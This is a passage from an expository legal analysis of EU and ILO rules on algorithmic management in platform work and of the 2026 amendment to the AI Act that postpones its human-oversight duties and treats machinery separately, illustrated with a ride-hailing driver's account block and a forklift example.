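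The convention requires much less than the directive does for automated systems. Platforms must tell workers in advance that they use such systems to monitor work or generate decisions, and how far this affects working conditions. Workers can request a written explanation of any system-generated decision that significantly harms their work. They can also request a review "as appropriate" if the decision withholds payment, blocks their account or ends their contract. States must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in these procedures.

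In Baum and Laux's terms, the convention requires corrective human involvement, while the directive requires constitutive involvement, meaning that a person must take part in the decision to block an account. Under the convention, software may block a courier's account without anyone reviewing the case until the courier complains. The convention sets no fixed time limit for that review, does not require regular evaluation of the system and does not protect staff who override it.

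The right to a review also covers only decisions "generated by" an automated system. A platform could argue that an employee who confirmed the software's proposal generated the decision, which would recreate the problem that the word "solely" causes in the GDPR. Bot Populi criticises the information duties too, because platforms need not disclose what data their systems use or what role people play in supposedly automated processes. The final text omits several transparency provisions from an earlier draft.

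The ILO convention will bind only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after the second ratification, so not before June 2027. Countries may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they face substantial special problems. EU member states have to ratify it individually because the EU is not a member of the ILO. By contrast, the EU has joined the AI Convention in place of its member states. The ILO convention would change most in countries where workers have no right to an explanation or review.

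### A driver's account and a fraud alert

Suppose Nora drives for a ride-hailing app. The app's fraud software flags her because five of her trips were much longer than the recommended routes. She had taken detours around a closed bridge.

If Nora's country has fully implemented the directive, the software may alert the platform's staff but must not block her itself. An employee who opens the trip records and checks the traffic reports will see why she took the detours. If the employee instead blocks her after ten seconds without opening anything, the platform must give her written reasons by the time the block takes effect. She can then discuss the case with the contact person, send proof of the closure and request a review.

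If the block infringed Nora's rights, the platform must lift it or, if that is not possible, compensate her. The directive requires this "within two weeks of the adoption of the decision". The platform also has two weeks to reply to her request, so if "the decision" means the original block, the deadline could pass before she receives the reply. National law could clarify this.

The directive may also make it easier for her to prove that the review was superficial. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court expected the company to show what its staff did. Even if her national court does not expect this of the platform, the directive requires the court to have the power to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential evidence. A log showing the ten seconds would help her argue that no human really took the decision.

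The outcome changes if Nora counts as a "business user" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms (roughly, someone who sells services to consumers through an intermediary). A licensed taxi driver who receives bookings through an app might qualify. Uber drivers probably do not, because in 2017 the Court of Justice classified an Uber service as transport rather than mere intermediation. A business user keeps the right to have a human decide on the block, but has no rights under Article 11. If the employee properly examined the file and still made a mistake, Article 22 of the GDPR does not help either, so the driver has to rely on the 2019 regulation, which requires platforms to give reasons and, unless they are small, to have a complaints procedure.

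The ILO convention has no such exclusion for business users, so it could fill this gap in a country that ratifies it. But it lets states take a worker's employment status into account, which may weaken the right for the self-employed.

If Nora works in a country that missed the deadline, she depends mainly on the GDPR. The platform may claim that automatic blocking is necessary for its contract with her. The Dutch data protection authority did not accept Uber's automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A court may still disagree with the authority.

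Such errors may be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from outside the EU, but they suggest that it matters whether a person checks the decision before the worker loses income or only afterwards.

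### Rules for platforms or for every workplace

Employers object that sector-specific rules multiply their duties. For the same fraud software, a platform must carry out a data protection impact assessment and evaluate the system's effects every two years. If the software is high-risk AI, the platform will also have to monitor it and keep logs under the AI Act. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, warn that the stricter requirements for automated systems may be challenging in some member states.

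This objection is strongest where the laws require separate records of the same facts. The directive avoids some of this duplication by using the GDPR's existing impact assessment and supervisory authorities. The objection is weaker against the rule that a human must decide on a block, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act contains an equivalent. However, that rule burdens platforms that operate at night, which need someone on duty who can quickly suspend a driver accused of assault.

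Trade unions want to extend protection against algorithmic management to all workplaces. In ETUC's *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive* (2025), the confederation's secretary Tea Jarc warned that platform work and the abuse of algorithmic management were spreading to more sectors. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a legal blog post, cites an OECD survey in which 79% of managers in the European countries covered worked for firms with at least one algorithmic management tool. The post argues that workers need an explanation and a review because software has power over their livelihood, whether or not they work through an app. A supermarket warehouse worker, like a courier, can lose shifts because of a score.

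The post also acknowledges that the same safeguards may not suit every workplace, since some employees already have good ways to appeal. Extending the requirement that a human decide on dismissals would probably be a small burden on ordinary employers, because a manager usually makes that decision anyway. Requiring a bakery with eight employees to evaluate its shift-planning software every two years would be harder to justify.

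In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose EU rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces. The Commission began consulting unions and employers that month on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the subjects, and planned to propose the act in late 2026. Employers' organisations argue that existing laws are enough. Article 2(11) of the AI Act already lets member states give all workers more protection.

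## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act: later dates and a new rule for machinery

Employers that use AI to hire or manage people were due to have competent overseers in place by 2 August 2026, when the AI Act's duties for most high-risk systems would have begun to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed those duties. It changes when Article 14 applies and to which products, but not the article's wording.

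The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and welfare benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment delayed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year.

### Late standards and late authorities

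According to the regulation's preamble, the legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards, the official guidance and the national enforcement authorities were not ready in time. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had designated their authority, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without good reason.

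These reasons are stronger for Article 14 than for Article 26. A software company that guesses wrongly what an authority will accept may have to redesign its product. An employer does not need a technical standard to choose a competent recruiter, train her and let her reject the software's ranking. The employer does need the provider's instructions, however, and the provider's duty to supply them is also postponed. The legislators could have applied part of Article 26 earlier, but they postponed the whole group of duties.

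### From a flexible trigger to fixed dates

The European Commission had proposed tying the dates to its own decision that enough support was available, in the form of standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III uses and twelve months after it for products. If the Commission took no decision, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The final law keeps only these two fixed dates.

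The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for member states' officials, defended the trigger as a lesson from the original timetable, which had not allowed enough time for preparation. It argued that the end dates made the mechanism predictable. But a company would have known only the latest possible date, and could have had as little as six months' notice of an earlier one. The test was also loose, because the Commission would have judged whether the support, including its own guidelines, was "adequate".

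The preamble does not directly explain why the legislators dropped the trigger, but it refers to legal certainty and to avoiding further delays. A fixed date serves both aims better than one that depends on a future decision. However, the duties cannot start early even if the standards are ready. For human oversight this probably makes little difference, since the draft standard is unlikely to be finished before spring 2027. A Commission decision in April 2027, for example, would have brought the Annex III duties forward by only about two months.

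The duties must start by the fixed dates, even without a standard, unless the EU changes the law again. The amended Act requires the Commission's planned guidelines to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as the provider's in Article 14.

### When product law can replace parts of the AI Act

The legislators argued longest about products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they had expected to agree in late April 2026, but disagreements over Annex I delayed them. The deal they reached on 7 May treats machinery differently from most other products.

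The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 for products that remain under the AI Act's full rules, such as medical devices. These acts can limit an AI Act duty where the product's own safety law protects people at least equally well, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within three months.

Suppose the law on medical devices already required the maker of an AI-controlled infusion pump to let a nurse stop it safely. The Commission could then limit the matching duty in Article 14, so that the maker would not have to prove the same thing twice. If the medical law did not address automation bias, the Commission would have to leave that part of Article 14 in place. The comparison will be harder where the two laws have different aims. Product law mostly protects health and safety, whereas Article 14 also protects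 fundamental rights. For example, a pump that is safe on average may still work worse for some groups of patients.

The Commission's power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would still have to assign a trained nurse with the authority to intervene, whatever the Commission decided about the manufacturer.

### Machinery under its own regulation

The amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's full rules by moving the Machinery Regulation of 2023 to a different part of Annex I. As a result, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply directly to AI that is a machine or a safety component of one. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards cover AI, manufacturers can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

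The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, already contains some rules on supervision. Autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless forklifts, need a supervisory function that remotely sends a person information and warnings of danger. The supervisor can start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not be able to run while this function is inactive. People must be able to correct machines with "self-evolving" behaviour at all times, and these machines must record data on their safety-related decisions.

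This is stricter than Article 14 on one point, since Article 14 does not expressly prevent a system from running unsupervised. But the supervisory function is compulsory only for mobile machines, so a fixed robot arm does not need one. The rules also do not mention automation bias, and the machine's warning helps an inattentive supervisor only if its sensors detect the danger.

The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on the design of high-risk systems, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. The list does not include Article 26, so a factory's duty to train the people who work with a machine will continue to come from general workplace safety law, which was not written with AI in mind. The factory may still have to comply with Article 26 for other software. For example, a separate program that rates its workers'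 performance falls under Annex III from December 2027.

### A narrower "safety component"

A component that is not a safety component does not make a product's AI high-risk, so its provider has no duty under Article 14. The preamble to the amendment says the old definition of "safety component" risked covering too much. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control does not count if that use has nothing to do with safety.

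A component still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the change is smaller than it first appears. Software that makes a lift wait on the busiest floor to save passengers time is not a safety component, because people would only wait longer if it failed. If the same software also controlled the doors and could close them on someone, it would be a safety component, even if the manufacturer advertised it as a convenience. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by describing the purpose differently, although it will usually be the first to judge what a failure could do.

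### A softer duty to train staff

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", roughly the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly. This duty applied to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. The Commission wanted to replace it with a duty for itself and the member states, because the existing one was vague but could lead to fines. The legislators kept a duty for companies but weakened it. Companies must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

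A recruitment agency could probably comply with the staff training rule by offering a short online course, even if a recruiter finished it without understanding why the software ranks applicants wrongly. That matters more during the delay because the rule is the AI Act's only general one on staff training that already applies. National and EU authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

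The loss for oversight may still be modest, because experiments have found little evidence that general AI courses help, and the stricter training duty in Article 26 remains in the Act.

### Systems already on the market

Systems that were on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The 2024 Act left unclear whether this exemption covered a whole product line or only the individual copies already sold. The preamble to the amendment clarifies that it covers the product line, so a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling others of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements.

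For example, a company could sell a ranking program to its first customer in November 2027 and to 500 more by 2031. None of these copies would need the override and monitoring functions that Article 14 requires. The postponement widens the exemption, since products first sold between August 2026 and December 2027 would previously have had to comply.

The rule also gives companies a reason to leave a confusing screen alone, because redesigning it so that recruiters notice errors more easily might count as a "significant" change and bring the whole system under the Act. The preamble first says that the exemption lasts while the design "remains unchanged", then that a significant change ends it, so small improvements should be safe. It does not say whether retraining the software on new data counts as a change of design, which could matter more than changes to the screen.

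Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems have not changed. Private employers and banks have no such final deadline. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in the EU's large databases, which border and police authorities use.

### What requires oversight in the meantime

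The postponement does not affect other laws. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that employers must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, collective agreements, and national duties to explain their algorithms. In Portugal, they must give that information to individual workers as well as to their representatives.

| Who uses the AI | What applies before December 2027 | What comes later |
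|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranking applicants | GDPR Article 22 if software alone rejects someone; national information duties and collective agreements; AI literacy | Articles 14 and 26 from 2 December 2027, except for older systems of unchanged design |
| A welfare office checking claims | GDPR Article 22 and the safeguards in any national law that permits automated decisions; national administrative law, such as Italy's rule that a person takes the decision; AI literacy | Articles 14, 26 and 27 from 2 December 2027; older systems by 2 August 2030 |
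| A factory with driverless forklifts | Machinery safety law, with supervision of autonomous mobile machines due from 20 January 2027; workplace safety law; AI literacy | AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

The delay matters most in cases like the recruiter's. If she actually reads each file but trusts the ranking too much, Article 22 does not apply, and until December 2027 no EU rule specifically requires her employer to check that she is competent to oversee the program. The welfare office is in a similar position under EU law, but national administrative law may require more of it.

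Article 22 hardly helps in the factory, because a forklift's failure to brake is not a decision about anyone's rights. Manufacturers still have to assess the risks of their machines. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to base that assessment on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology.

### Can Article 86 work before the high-risk rules apply?

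artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date of the right to an explanation. But that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the amendment postponed almost all of Article 6, which decides this.

The European Commission raised this problem in its December 2025 slides. In its view, no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 may apply formally but has no practical effect.

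This is more convincing than the objection that the list in Annex III already exists. Article 6 exempts some of the listed systems, such as those that only do preparatory work, so without Article 6 nobody could say which listed systems Article 86 covers. The legislators knew of the Commission's view for months and did not add a rule to make Article 86 work earlier. A court could still decide otherwise, but an applicant who wants an explanation before December 2027 would do better to rely on the GDPR, if software alone rejected her, or on national law.

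The exemption for existing systems may weaken Article 86 for much longer. Under it, "this Regulation" applies to those who use an older high-risk system only if the design changes significantly, and Article 86 is part of the regulation. Read literally, this means an employer that still uses an unchanged program in 2032 would not have to explain the program's role in a rejection. The preamble supports a narrower reading, since it discusses the requirements and certification that providers face when they sell more units, and explaining a decision does not require redesigning the product. But the wording of the exemption itself supports the literal reading, which favours the employer.

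### Cost, certainty and the workers in between

The Commission based its case for the amendment on savings. In its explanatory memorandum, which the Council of the European Union circulated in November 2025, it estimated that the proposal could save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million in administrative costs. The final law probably saves less, because the legislators restored some duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. The estimate also leaves out the harm the delay does to people whose cases a trained overseer might have corrected. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment, since it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. This reasoning is hard to accept for the dates, because starting the deployers' duties earlier was an obvious alternative.

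The Commission also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the requirements themselves stayed the same. Their content is unchanged, but the later dates delay the protection they provide.

AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the trade associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the May deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while the consumer organisation BEUC thought it weakened key protections. Companies have a fair point about certainty, since a provider that designs its product before the standard exists may have to pay for a redesign. Fixed dates partly address that concern, but without the standard the provider still does not know what to build.

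Trade unions object most strongly to the change for machinery. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) blame the change on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the driver has to brake himself. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani say the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent to the AI Act's specific duties, and that standards cannot create protection the law does not guarantee.

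Their account of the existing law is somewhat too bleak, because the Machinery Regulation's rule on recording safety-related decisions addresses this kind of failure. However, it is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a braking system that stopped learning before the manufacturer sold it. The word "limbo" also needs qualifying, because once the legislators had chosen August 2028, the AI Act's duties for products would not have applied before then anyway, and the new machinery requirements are due by the same day. Workers lose protection only if the Commission is late or its requirements are weaker. Both are real risks, and Article 14 will not apply to machinery as a fallback if the Commission misses its deadline.

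Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side. She considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. Much of this is right for human oversight. Article 14 is as general as it was in 2024, and the amendment does not explain what it means to oversee a system "effectively", so providers will have to learn that from standards or guidelines. But the extra time also has lasting effects, because a hiring program that reaches the market in autumn 2027 may never have to meet Article 14.
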